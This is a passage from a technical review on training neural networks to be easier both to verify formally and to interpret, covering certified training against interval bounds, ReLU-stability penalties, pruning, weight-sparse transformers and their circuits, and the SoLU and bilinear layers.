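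The penalty mostly moves whichever limit is closer to zero. If the limits are −0.1 and 2, a small change in the lower limit affects the product twenty times as much as the same change in the upper one, so training raises the lower limit until the neuron is always on. With limits of −2 and 0.1, it lowers the upper limit until the neuron is always off. The curve is almost flat for a neuron with limits of −5 and 5, so the penalty has little effect on it. This may be part of why the method reduces accuracy so little, since the neurons it keeps always on or always off are mainly ones that were barely switching.

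Computing exact limits at every training step would take too long, so Xiao and colleagues used a refined form of interval bounds. These are wider than the exact limits, so the penalty also applies to some stable neurons, but it still applies to every unstable one.

They tested the penalty on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixels range from 0 to 1, allowing changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. With a heavy penalty, the network had 16% as many unstable neurons as it did without one, and verification was 65 times faster, but test accuracy fell by one percentage point. Lighter penalties reduced accuracy by less than half a point and made verification 4 to 13 times faster, in addition to a large speedup from sparse weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, verification was only 1.6 to 3.7 times faster.

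Certified accuracy can mislead, as the hardest CIFAR-10 test shows. With changes of up to 8/255, the penalty raised certified accuracy from 7.09% to 20.27%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45% and accuracy under a strong attack fell from 31.28% to 26.78%. The penalised network probably withstood fewer changes than the original. Its certified accuracy was higher mainly because the solver could finish more proofs within the limit of 120 seconds per image.

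### Training against interval bounds

Certified training optimises the worst-case limits directly. For each training image, the program computes interval bounds, which form a box of possible values at each layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule for one layer with weights W and constants **b**. If the box has centre **μ** and radius **r**, the next box has centre W**μ** + **b** and radius |W|**r**, where |W| is W with the minus signs removed. The program then applies the ReLU to both ends of each interval. At the output, it computes the loss from the worst scores the box allows. If the correct class still has the highest score, the network is provably robust for that image.

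This loss has no term for stable neurons, but minimising it favours them. Because |W| has no negative entries, errors never cancel, and the boxes keep growing unless the weights are small. A neuron that is always off passes on an interval of zero width, so switching neurons off is an easy way to keep the boxes narrow. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a comparison of certified training methods, cites earlier work showing that interval training systematically switches neurons off.

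*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) notes that training with tighter bounds does not necessarily produce better networks. The usual explanation is that tighter bounds make the loss jump or change sharply as the weights change, which makes it harder to minimize with gradient descent.

Plain interval training (IBP) also guards against combinations of values that no real input can produce. This wastes the network's capacity, so newer methods mix IBP with adversarial training. SABR uses an attack to find a damaging input and draws a smaller box around it. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the loss under attack and the interval loss. In CTBENCH's best setting for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the interval loss had a weight of 1%.

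These mixtures are more accurate, but their proofs are harder to find. The table gives CTBENCH's results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

| Training method | Accuracy | Certified by interval bounds alone | Certified with case-splitting | Unstable neurons (estimated range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 54.22% | 55.99% | 0.97–1.26% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 12.12% | 63.61% | 1.37–2.82% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 0.62% | 64.41% | 1.53–3.42% |

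Interval bounds alone certify nearly everything a full solver can for the IBP network, but almost nothing for the MTL-IBP network. The best certified accuracy therefore comes from a network whose neurons still switch a little and needs a slow solver to handle the switching. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that researchers should return to aiming for proofs that are quick to compute, partly because few groups have the computing time for a full solver.

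### How much switching remains

CTBENCH is the best source on what certified training does to neurons, because Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer network with six certified methods and two adversarial ones, and tuned each method separately. To estimate the number of unstable neurons, they ran 50 randomly altered copies of each image through the network and counted the neurons that switched. This count is a lower limit because random copies can miss a switch. Interval bounds give the upper limit, and the table above shows the resulting ranges.

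On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.1, the IBP network had about a third as many unstable neurons as a network trained with EDAC, a strong adversarial method. Adversarial training alone greatly reduced switching compared with standard training. So some of the benefit seems to come from making a network robust by any method, and interval bounds add to it. Training with a larger allowed change did not always reduce switching further.

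Mao and colleagues also measured the share of neurons that were on for an unaltered image. With standard training, it was 42.99% on MNIST and 35.79% on CIFAR-10. With perturbations of up to 0.1 on MNIST, MTL-IBP and another mixed method, TAPS, left fewer neurons on than plain IBP but were more accurate. At 0.3, they kept more neurons on, apparently because the harder task required them. Mao and colleagues found no consistent pattern across datasets, so certified training does not reliably leave only a few neurons on.

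### The price in accuracy

CTBENCH's results also show how the cost depends on the task. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy, MTL-IBP | Certified accuracy, MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.50% | 99.47% | 99.18% | 98.37% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.50% | 99.43% | 98.74% | 93.90% |
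| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 91.27% | 88.67% | 78.82% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 91.27% | 78.71% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 47.96% | 46.78% | 35.97% | 27.73% |

On MNIST with perturbations up to 0.1, guaranteeing robustness for nearly every image lowers accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 with perturbations up to 8/255, accuracy drops by 37 points, and the guarantee covers barely a third of the images.

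Most of that accuracy loss comes from making robustness provable, rather than from making the network better at withstanding attacks. At 8/255, the adversarially trained network in the table withstood attacks on 35.93% of images and the MTL-IBP network on 36.02%, but the adversarially trained network was 24 points more accurate on unaltered images. A stronger attack might lower its 35.93% figure. The solver could not rule this out, because it failed to certify any of the first ten images for that network within 1,000 seconds each.

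The methods also tend to fail on the same images. At 8/255, all six certified methods failed to produce a proof for the same 5,206 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Mao and colleagues would have expected 766 if the methods had failed independently. Some images are evidently hard for all six, so choosing a different method does not help much.

Better tuning has recovered part of the loss for small changes. Kaulen and colleagues automatically searched 300 configurations of each method on each task. On TinyImageNet, they found an MTL-IBP network with 39.75% accuracy and 30.67% certified accuracy, both clearly higher than CTBENCH's figures. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, however, plain IBP reached 52.59% accuracy and 35.09% certified accuracy, close to the newest methods' results. They conclude that progress on larger changes has stalled.

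Kaulen and colleagues add that all these figures are somewhat optimistic, because they chose their settings by looking at results on the test images. This is common in the field, and they did it so that others could compare the numbers. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with images held out from the training set, the results were almost always worse.

### Lighter methods

Computing worst-case limits throughout training is slow and can make training unstable. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that avoids computing them. It uses an attack to find a nearby input that disturbs the neurons as much as possible, then trains the network to respond similarly to that input and the original. To measure similarity, the method treats the values entering each layer's ReLUs as a vector and compares the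 vectors' directions for the two inputs. Ideally it would count the neurons whose on/off state stays the same, but that count has no useful slope for training to follow.

This is an imperfect stand-in because the vectors (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) point in almost the same direction, even though the second neuron has switched. The method also checks only one neighbour at a time, so a solver is needed afterwards to determine whether a neuron is stable over the whole set.

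Liu and colleagues used this kind of training on an MNIST network with 1.9 million parameters, then tried to verify 1,000 images, with a limit of 120 seconds each. At a perturbation size of 0.2, they verified 46.3% of the images, compared with at most 2.3% using their versions of two adversarial methods and the ReLU-stability penalty. Accuracy was 99.0%, compared with 99.1% to 99.3% for the other methods. At 0.3, 52.5% of the neurons were stable, compared with 0.1% or fewer for the other methods, but the solver could not verify any images. It may have had too many cases to search, because nearly half of the neurons could still switch.

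The comparison with the ReLU-stability penalty is probably unfair. On a smaller network, Liu and colleagues verified 3.9% of images at 0.3 using the penalty. Xiao and colleagues had reported 80.68% for a network that appears to have the same layout, with an older solver and the same time limit. Xiao's network also had sparse weights and a tuned penalty, so the difference may come mostly from other parts of the training. The two methods also work well together. Adding consistency training to the penalty raised the share of verified images for the 1.9-million-parameter network from 1.5% to 88.5% at 0.2, and from zero to 38.9% at 0.3, while lowering accuracy by half a point.

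*VNN* (Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar, 2024) edits a network after training. For each layer, it solves a linear program that minimizes the total size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero. Each neuron must keep its on/off state on a set of validation inputs, and the network must give the same answers. The method does not directly target unstable neurons. It makes verification easier mainly because, with fewer weights, less error builds up as the verifier passes its bounds from layer to layer.

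For an MNIST network with two layers of 100 neurons, the edit raised the share of images that a fast verifier could prove robust to perturbations of up to 0.02 from 33.5% to 85%. For a network with five layers of 200 neurons, the share rose from 0.5% to 29.5% at 0.02 but stayed at zero at 0.05. Accuracy on MNIST hardly changed. Average accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.5% for a group of networks that detect epileptic seizures and rose slightly for a group that detects irregular heartbeats.

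Baninajjar and colleagues also used an exact solver on their smallest network to see whether the edit had made it more robust or only easier to verify. The solver checked 1,800 pairs, each made up of a test image and a wrong class. It ran out of time on 954 pairs for the original network and 288 for the edited one. For 269 pairs, it found a counterexample for the original network and a proof for the edited one, so the edit had removed real weaknesses. The reverse never happened.

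### What an interpreter gains

Certified training leaves fewer neurons that can switch near each image, so a local affine formula should hold over a wider area. But if 1% of 50,000 neurons can still switch, those 500 are enough to divide the area around an image into a great many regions with different formulas. A formula with thousands of coefficients is also just as hard to read when it holds over a wider area.

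When a method does leave fewer neurons on, an interpreter has fewer to inspect for each image, but still learns little about what the remaining neurons mean. Stability only means that small changes to an image don't switch a neuron on or off, so a stable neuron can still be polysemantic, responding to unrelated things in different images. For example, a neuron could stay on under small changes to an image of a dog and also under small changes to an image of a lorry.

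Switching neurons off could even make the rest harder to interpret, because the network must either drop some features or pack them more tightly into the remaining neurons. The accuracy losses on CIFAR-10 suggest that certified networks drop some features, but CTBENCH did not examine features. Research on superposition in adversarially trained networks is relevant but may not apply to training with interval bounds.

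Some of the techniques may also remove the neurons that an interpreter would most like to find. Before applying their penalty, Xiao and colleagues replaced any neuron that was on for fewer than 10% of training images with a constant zero. This made verification nearly twice as fast and lowered accuracy by 0.05 points. But each digit makes up about a tenth of MNIST, so a neuron that responded only to sevens with a crossbar would be removed.

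In the strictest setting of the post-training edit, every neuron must give exactly the same output as before on the 200 validation images, so any neuron that responded to several unrelated things in those images still does. It has fewer incoming connections, which should make them easier to trace. But an explanation based on the original network might fail on other images, because a first-layer neuron has 784 incoming weights and 200 images are too few to determine them all.

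The closest study of features in certified networks seems to be *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Singh and Singh, 2023). It examines which neurons in the last layer before the output are needed for a robustness proof. The method ranks these neurons by the largest contribution each could make to the result, removes the lower half and checks whether the verifier can still complete the proof. It then repeats this on smaller groups until it has covered every neuron.

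The proofs usually needed only a handful of neurons. On CIFAR-10, with very small changes to the images, they needed an average of 10.4 neurons for a standard network and 5.3 for one trained with CROWN-IBP, a certified training method. On MNIST, the standard network needed fewer, with an average of 2.2 compared with 5.8. The networks had different sizes and the averages cover different images, so these results do not show that certified training makes proofs simpler.

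Banerjee and colleagues then plotted which pixels the most important neuron responded to. The maps for standard networks included a lot of background. The maps for CROWN-IBP networks left out most of the background, but also some meaningful parts of the object. The clearest maps came from networks trained with a combination of adversarial and certified methods. These results fit the idea that strict certified training discards useful features along with fragile ones, although Banerjee and colleagues judged the maps by eye.

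These neurons are not a circuit in the usual sense. The method removes a neuron by setting its outgoing weights to zero, which can also delete evidence against the correct class and make the proof easier. The remaining neurons are enough to prove robustness for the reduced network, but the full network may reach its answer differently. The pixel maps are only saliency maps.

None of these studies tested whether individual neurons in certified networks have single meanings, or traced a circuit through such a network, so the question appears to be open. It should be fairly easy to investigate, because Mao and colleagues have released their trained networks. Researchers could label neurons in networks with the same architecture and dataset, and check whether neurons in the certified networks are easier to label.

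## Sparse weights

Another way to change a network is to make its weights sparse by removing most of the connections between its neurons. There is good evidence that this helps with both verification and interpretability. Solvers finish more proofs on sparse image classifiers, and sparse language models contain much smaller circuits. But these results come from very different networks, and nobody seems to have measured both benefits on the same one.

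### What a zero weight does for a solver

A solver encodes each neuron's weighted sum as a constraint, and each zero weight removes one term from that constraint. Zero weights also tighten the bounds on the sum. Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs, each with a range of width 0.1 and a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. Interval bounds give the sum a range of width 1. If 90 of the weights become zero and the rest stay the same, the width falls to 0.1, and the range is much less likely to contain zero.

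Sparse weights shorten verification far more if they also stabilise neurons. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) explains that stabilising a neuron halves the worst-case number of subproblems, while deleting terms only makes each subproblem faster to solve.

Xiao and colleagues tested sparse weights before they added their penalty on unstable neurons. They started with adversarial training on MNIST, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. They added L1 regularisation, which penalises the total size of the weights and so pushes unneeded ones towards zero. Finally, they set the remaining small weights to zero.

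| Training | Test accuracy | Proved robust | Average solve time | Time limit | Images tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s | 3,600 s | 100 |
| With L1 regularisation | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22 s | 120 s | 10,000 |
| With L1 regularisation and pruning | 98.99% | 89.13% | 12 s | 120 s | 10,000 |

The average solve time is 250 times shorter for the pruned network, but its shorter time limit accounts for some of the difference. If both averages include images on which the solver ran out of time, as the dense network's evidently does, then the solver ran out of time on at most a tenth of the pruned network's images. Allowing an hour for each of those would raise the pruned network's average to at most about 350 seconds, which is still eight times faster than the dense network's. The rise in the share of images proved robust is harder to dispute, because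 the solver had far less time per image for the pruned network. These figures are from 2018, and a current solver might perform much better on the dense network.

Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, found a smaller benefit. They trained small classifiers normally, then pruned them by removing either individual weights or whole neurons. The table shows the number of problems that three solvers settled within ten minutes each, for the smaller MNIST network and the heaviest pruning.

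| Network | Hidden neurons | Weights | Accuracy | Marabou (of 19) | MIPVerify (of 20) | ERAN (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 112 | 52,896 | 98.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights removed | 112 | 5,290 | 98.2% | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Neurons removed | 27 | 9,624 | 95.1% | 18 | 16 | 20 |

The neuron-pruned network was much easier to verify than the weight-pruned one, even though it had nearly twice as many weights. Guidotti and colleagues explain that an exact solver needs variables and constraints for every ReLU, and removing weights leaves most of these in place. When they ran ERAN without its exact solver, so that it only computed bounds, the weight-pruned network was faster to verify. It took 0.23 seconds per image, compared with 0.40 for the neuron-pruned network and 2.12 for the original. On a network with 224 hidden neurons, MIPVerify and the full version of ERAN could not settle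 any problem, even with 90% of the weights removed.

Heavy pruning also seemed to cause numerical errors. Marabou sometimes reported immediately that no counterexample existed, and MIPVerify sometimes returned invalid numbers. Guidotti and colleagues counted these cases as unsolved, but a user who trusted Marabou's answer would have had a false proof.

Xiao and colleagues' gain may therefore have come largely from stabler neurons. They trained against attacks and penalised large weights, both of which should narrow the range of each neuron's sum. *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) provides more direct evidence for this explanation. As adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks were pruned, the share of unstable neurons generally fell. With 3% of the convolutional weights left, the solver proved 23.5% of images robust to changes of up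 to 2/255, up from 1.5%, and the average time halved to 135 seconds. But accuracy fell from 82.4% to 62.2%. Li and colleagues explain that a network with only stable neurons is linear, so networks lose expressive power as they become easier to verify.

Li and colleagues had better results with certified training. Keeping 13% of the weights raised accuracy from 54.1% to 61.0% and certified accuracy from 43.0% to 50.1%. But their dense network was a weak baseline. The dense IBP network in CTBENCH beat even the pruned network on both measures at the same perturbation size. Li and colleagues also used the same 200 images to choose the best of many pruned networks and to report results. The solve time hardly changed, so pruning seems to have improved the network's training more than the solver's speed.

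Which weights are removed also matters. Baninajjar and colleagues remove weights while preserving each neuron's on/off state on validation inputs. They report that their MNIST networks were up to 46 times more verification-friendly than networks pruned by weight size alone.

### Training a transformer with few connections

The main evidence for interpretability comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025). They trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They started with a dense model and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also limited activations, though less strictly, keeping the largest quarter of the values at each point in the network.

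In a dense model, every neuron can read from every channel (coordinate) of the residual stream, so training can spread one feature across many channels without needing extra connections. When each neuron has only a few connections, spreading a feature uses up connections that the model needs elsewhere, so training favours giving a feature its own neuron or channel. The essay *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* adds that weight sparsity is a simple way to guarantee that no interference weights remain, meaning connections that exist only as a side effect of overlapping features.

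Gao and colleagues then looked for circuits behind 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. The nodes in these circuits were neurons, attention channels, and reads from or writes to residual-stream channels, and the edges were the nonzero weights between them. For each task, they used an optimiser to learn which nodes to delete, balancing the model's error on the task against the circuit's size. Deleting a node meant freezing it at its average activation over the training data (mean ablation). The target error corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of roughly 86%.

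At the same pretraining loss, which measures how well a language model predicts text, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in the dense one. Gao and colleagues also ran the opposite test, ablating only the circuit, and performance on the task collapsed. The circuits were therefore sufficient and necessary for the tasks, at least on average and under mean ablation.

Part of the 16-fold difference arises because Gao and colleagues count edges. A dense model has an edge between almost every pair of nodes that could be connected, so the sparse model would have fewer edges even if both used the same number of nodes for a task. Counting nodes would be a fairer test of whether the model has separated its features.

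### How one circuit closes a string

Their clearest example is a circuit that closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges and relies on one attention head. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, then copies a value from the tokens whose keys match best.

The circuit works in two steps:

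1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the neuron that detects quotation marks as its key and the neuron that distinguishes them as its value. At the end of the string, the head finds the opening mark and copies its type forward, which raises the probability of the matching closing mark.

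The query in this account is constant because the model always looks for a quotation mark. Gao and colleagues checked this simplification by fixing the query at one value throughout the training data. This raised the loss about a sixth as much as setting the query to zero did, so the constant captures most of what the query does.

This circuit uses only nine of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the model. Only some of the nodes have a single meaning across all the training data. The explanation of how the model closes strings is therefore almost complete, but it does not fully describe what each component does.

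Nested lists, which need two closing brackets instead of one, are a more revealing example. The model detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all preceding tokens and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. The average falls as a list gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets. It did, and so did dense models of similar capability. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than a low error on the original task, because the explanation predicted mistakes on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit.

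The nested-list circuit is also harder to isolate. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the parts the simplified account leaves out have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues spent about a researcher-day on each of the three circuits they studied by hand, and had chosen tasks whose circuits looked simple.

### The cost in capability and computing

Making a fixed-size model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Gao and colleagues found that widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights shrinks the circuits and improves the predictions, because training can place those weights in more positions. They could not scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while preserving interpretability. Barez and colleagues still listed that limit as a challenge in late 2026.

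Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. Graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying dense blocks of numbers. On the H100, a common chip, the circuits that do this can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the more flexible circuits that can skip scattered zeros. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues argue that the gap is too fundamental to close, and they don't expect to train a frontier model this way.

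### Do the circuits match the model?

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with models trained on short stories, counting nodes instead of edges. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. The benefit therefore depends on the task, but it doesn't come entirely from counting edges.

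Drori then tested the pruning program on a nonsense task: continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A language model should not have learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The ordinary version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. With enough nodes to choose from, pruning can apparently produce a behaviour through the choice of which parts of the model to delete.

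Pruning also changed how the model did real tasks. In one circuit, an attention head attended to the name in the sentence before pruning but gave every token equal attention afterward. In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori pruned it using only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. On sentences with two people of the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong.

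Drori acknowledges that these results are evidence against the pruning method more than against sparse training. Drori also replaced deleted activations with zero, which gave smaller circuits than replacing them with their mean (mean ablation) but may have made the circuits less faithful. With mean ablation, even the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits fall short of a stricter test, which replaces a deleted activation with values it takes on other inputs.

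### What single weights do

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without choosing a task. They asked whether a person could describe the inputs on which a given weight matters. For each sampled weight, they set the weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short rules describing those places, such as that the current token is "import" or "from".

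A good rule should apply where the weight matters and nowhere else. To test this, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim required that restoring the weight only where the rule applied recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and that restoring it only where the rule didn't apply recover no more than 25%. A rule also failed if it applied to more than half of the text. They then retested the best rule for each weight on ten new samples.

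| Model | Weights | Passed on the original text | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' code model | sparse | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's story model | sparse | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's story model | dense | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which share an architecture and training text. Testing the rules on new text was important here, because 13.2% of the dense model's weights had seemed interpretable until then.

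Each remaining weight in a sparse model tends to have a larger effect, which makes it easier to describe. Larger effects don't explain the whole difference, since the sparse models also did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with similar effects. The exact percentages are less certain, because changing the language model that wrote the rules moved the pass rates by up to about 30 points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

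Most nonzero weights in the sparse models still failed the test. Some may have a clear purpose that the rules could not express, because the rules rarely covered more than two or three neighbouring tokens. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

### Sparse stand-ins for dense models

Because sparse models take so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using them to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. The training objective favored accurate predictions even when the computation started in one model and finished in the other.

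Gao and colleagues then changed a channel in the sparse model that recorded the type of quotation mark, and translated the change into the dense model. This sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment with colons in Python code had a weaker effect. Both tests used four-layer models, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

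Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a dense weight matrix W from a trained model by a product AB of two sparse matrices. This creates a set of intermediate units, each connected to a few inputs and a few outputs. They choose A and B so that AB gives nearly the same results as W on a sample of real activations.

At matched accuracy, the sparse factorisation needed less than 1% of the data used by methods that train a replacement, and the resulting circuits generally had fewer active connections. Yan and colleagues tested it on single matrices in several models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. In GPT-2 Small, they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices at once, after further training the nonzero values. Exact factorisations with dense factors did not give the same advantage, so the benefit comes from the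 sparsity and not just from splitting the matrix.

Dense models may be easier to interpret than these projects assume. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that circuits made from the MLP neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse as those made from sparse autoencoder features.

Verification researchers also use sparse stand-ins. *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method that prunes a classifier and searches the pruned copy for counterexamples to the original. The copy can be a poor classifier, because a proposed counterexample is easy to check on the original network. A proof about the copy would not carry over to the original, because the two networks may differ on untested inputs. Explanations based on bridges or approximate factors have the same weakness.

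### How far the two benefits share a cause

Fewer connections help a solver and an interpreter for partly the same reason. A neuron with four inputs has a shorter constraint than one with 400 and is easier to trace. Beyond that, sparsity seems to help an exact solver most when it stabilises neurons or removes them altogether, and an interpreter most when the remaining neurons and channels each have one meaning.

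The factorisation W ≈ AB could make circuits smaller without making proofs easier. It leaves the number of ReLUs unchanged, so even an exact version would not reduce the number of cases a solver must consider. It can also loosen interval bounds, because they no longer account for cancellation between A and B, as in the earlier example with x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Proofs could then become harder for a simple verifier.

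Sparse transformers also keep most of the parts that are hard for solvers to handle. Attention still multiplies activations together, and normalisation still divides them by a measure of their overall size. Keeping only the largest quarter of the activations adds another difficulty, because a value can drop suddenly to zero when another overtakes it. A solver may therefore have to consider which values rank highest as well as which are positive. A small program derived from a sparse circuit would be a more realistic target for a solver than the transformer itself.

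Normalisation complicates interpretation as well. Drori found that pruning shrinks the activations, so the final normalisation step scales them up more than it did in the original model. A few surviving nodes can then affect the answer much more than they did before pruning. When Drori held the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger.

These experiments also add to the conflicting evidence on width. Gao and colleagues got better predictions and smaller circuits by widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. Guidotti and colleagues found that exact solvers did better with fewer neurons, even when more weights remained. The two results are compatible if sparse connections keep the extra neurons stable. Researchers could test this by training small ReLU networks with the same number of nonzero weights but different widths, then counting the unstable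 neurons and measuring the circuits in each.

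## Activation functions chosen for readability

Sparse training changes a network's connections, but researchers can also change its activation function. A change that helps interpretability may not help verification, because solvers rely on the ReLU being two straight pieces joined at zero, and the replacements that interpretability researchers have proposed are curved. The best-studied are SoLU, in which larger activations in a layer suppress smaller ones, and bilinear layers, which multiply weighted sums together instead of applying an activation function.

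### How SoLU makes neurons compete

Many language models of the early 2020s used the GeLU, a smoothed ReLU close to x·sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so each neuron scales its own input without regard to the others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the sigmoid with a softmax:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax raises *e* to the power of each entry in the vector, then divides each result by the total, which gives shares that add up to 1. SoLU multiplies each neuron's input by its share. If one neuron's input is much larger than the others, its share is close to 1 and the other shares are small.

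The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4. In the first, one neuron carries the whole signal and gets a share of 0.95, so the output is about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). In the second, each neuron gets a share of 0.25, so the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1. A feature spread over four neurons loses three-quarters of its strength, while a feature with its own neuron loses about 5%. This difference pushes training toward aligning features with neurons.

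In early experiments, SoLU alone made neurons much easier to read, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Larger models lost the most. Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm, a step that rescales the vector to a standard size, directly after SoLU. With it, models with 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size, and training slowed by less than 1%.

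### The blinded test of neuron meaning

To test whether the neurons had become more readable, some of the researchers judged 60 random neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one at each of five model sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly. They marked it interpretable if a single rule, such as "any phrase about music", explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

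In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons in a sample of 60, which could be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that larger models may represent subtler concepts that take more than two minutes to recognise, but they did not test this.

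They also tried a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU. It scored about halfway between the other two, so competition between neurons accounts for only part of the gain.

Some of the neurons responded to very specific text. Three responded to the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans. Another, in a one-layer model, responded to base64, a code that turns files into strings of letters and digits. Neurons in a one-layer model affect the output directly, so the researchers could check this interpretation against the neuron's weights, which raised the probability of mixed-case fragments and lowered that of common English words.

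### Features that LayerNorm brings back

LayerNorm ignores the overall scale of a vector. If SoLU shrinks a vector because its features are spread over many neurons, LayerNorm enlarges it again. The softmax divides every neuron's value by the same total, so that total cancels:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

The later layers therefore behave exactly as if each neuron had applied x·exp(x) by itself. Dividing by the total changes only the values a researcher reads before the LayerNorm.

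Elhage and colleagues warn that SoLU may have hidden some features instead of removing them. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responded to "left" and "right". The neuron's weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after the LayerNorm. This check was informal and not blinded, but it fits the fact that SoLU stopped hurting performance once the network could again use features spread across neurons. A researcher who looked only at the SoLU values could miss these features and believe the explanation was complete.

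In a note added later, Elhage and colleagues say they have become more pessimistic about their test. It checks whether a neuron has a single meaning when it fires strongly, and further experiments made them doubt that they could infer much about its weaker activations from this. The hidden features would be among those weaker activations, so the rise from 35% to 60% is poor evidence that SoLU reduced superposition. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), members of the same group turned to sparse autoencoders and examined the full range of activations.

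### Bilinear layers as sums of squares

Many current language models use a gated layer called SwiGLU. Each neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through a smooth activation function and multiplies the results. A bilinear layer leaves out the activation function:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. Lee Sharkey proposed bilinear layers for interpretability in 2023 because ordinary linear algebra can decompose them exactly.

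Suppose neuron *a* has the weight vectors **w**ₐ and **v**ₐ. Its output is (**w**ₐ·**x**)(**v**ₐ·**x**), which expands into products of pairs of inputs. To study one output direction **u**, such as the score for the digit 5, multiply each neuron's output by its weight uₐ in that direction and add the results. The sum is a quadratic form:

**u**·g(**x**) = **x**ᵀQ**x**, where Q = ½ Σₐ uₐ(**w**ₐ**v**ₐᵀ + **v**ₐ**w**ₐᵀ)

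Each entry of the matrix Q gives the strength with which one pair of inputs acts together. Q is symmetric, so it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, directions that Q stretches without turning. Call them **e**₁, **e**₂ and so on, each of length 1, and call the stretch factors (eigenvalues) λ₁, λ₂ and so on. Then

**x**ᵀQ**x** = λ₁(**e**₁·**x**)² + λ₂(**e**₂·**x**)² + …

This is exactly what the layer computes in direction **u**, for every input, and no term mixes two eigenvectors.

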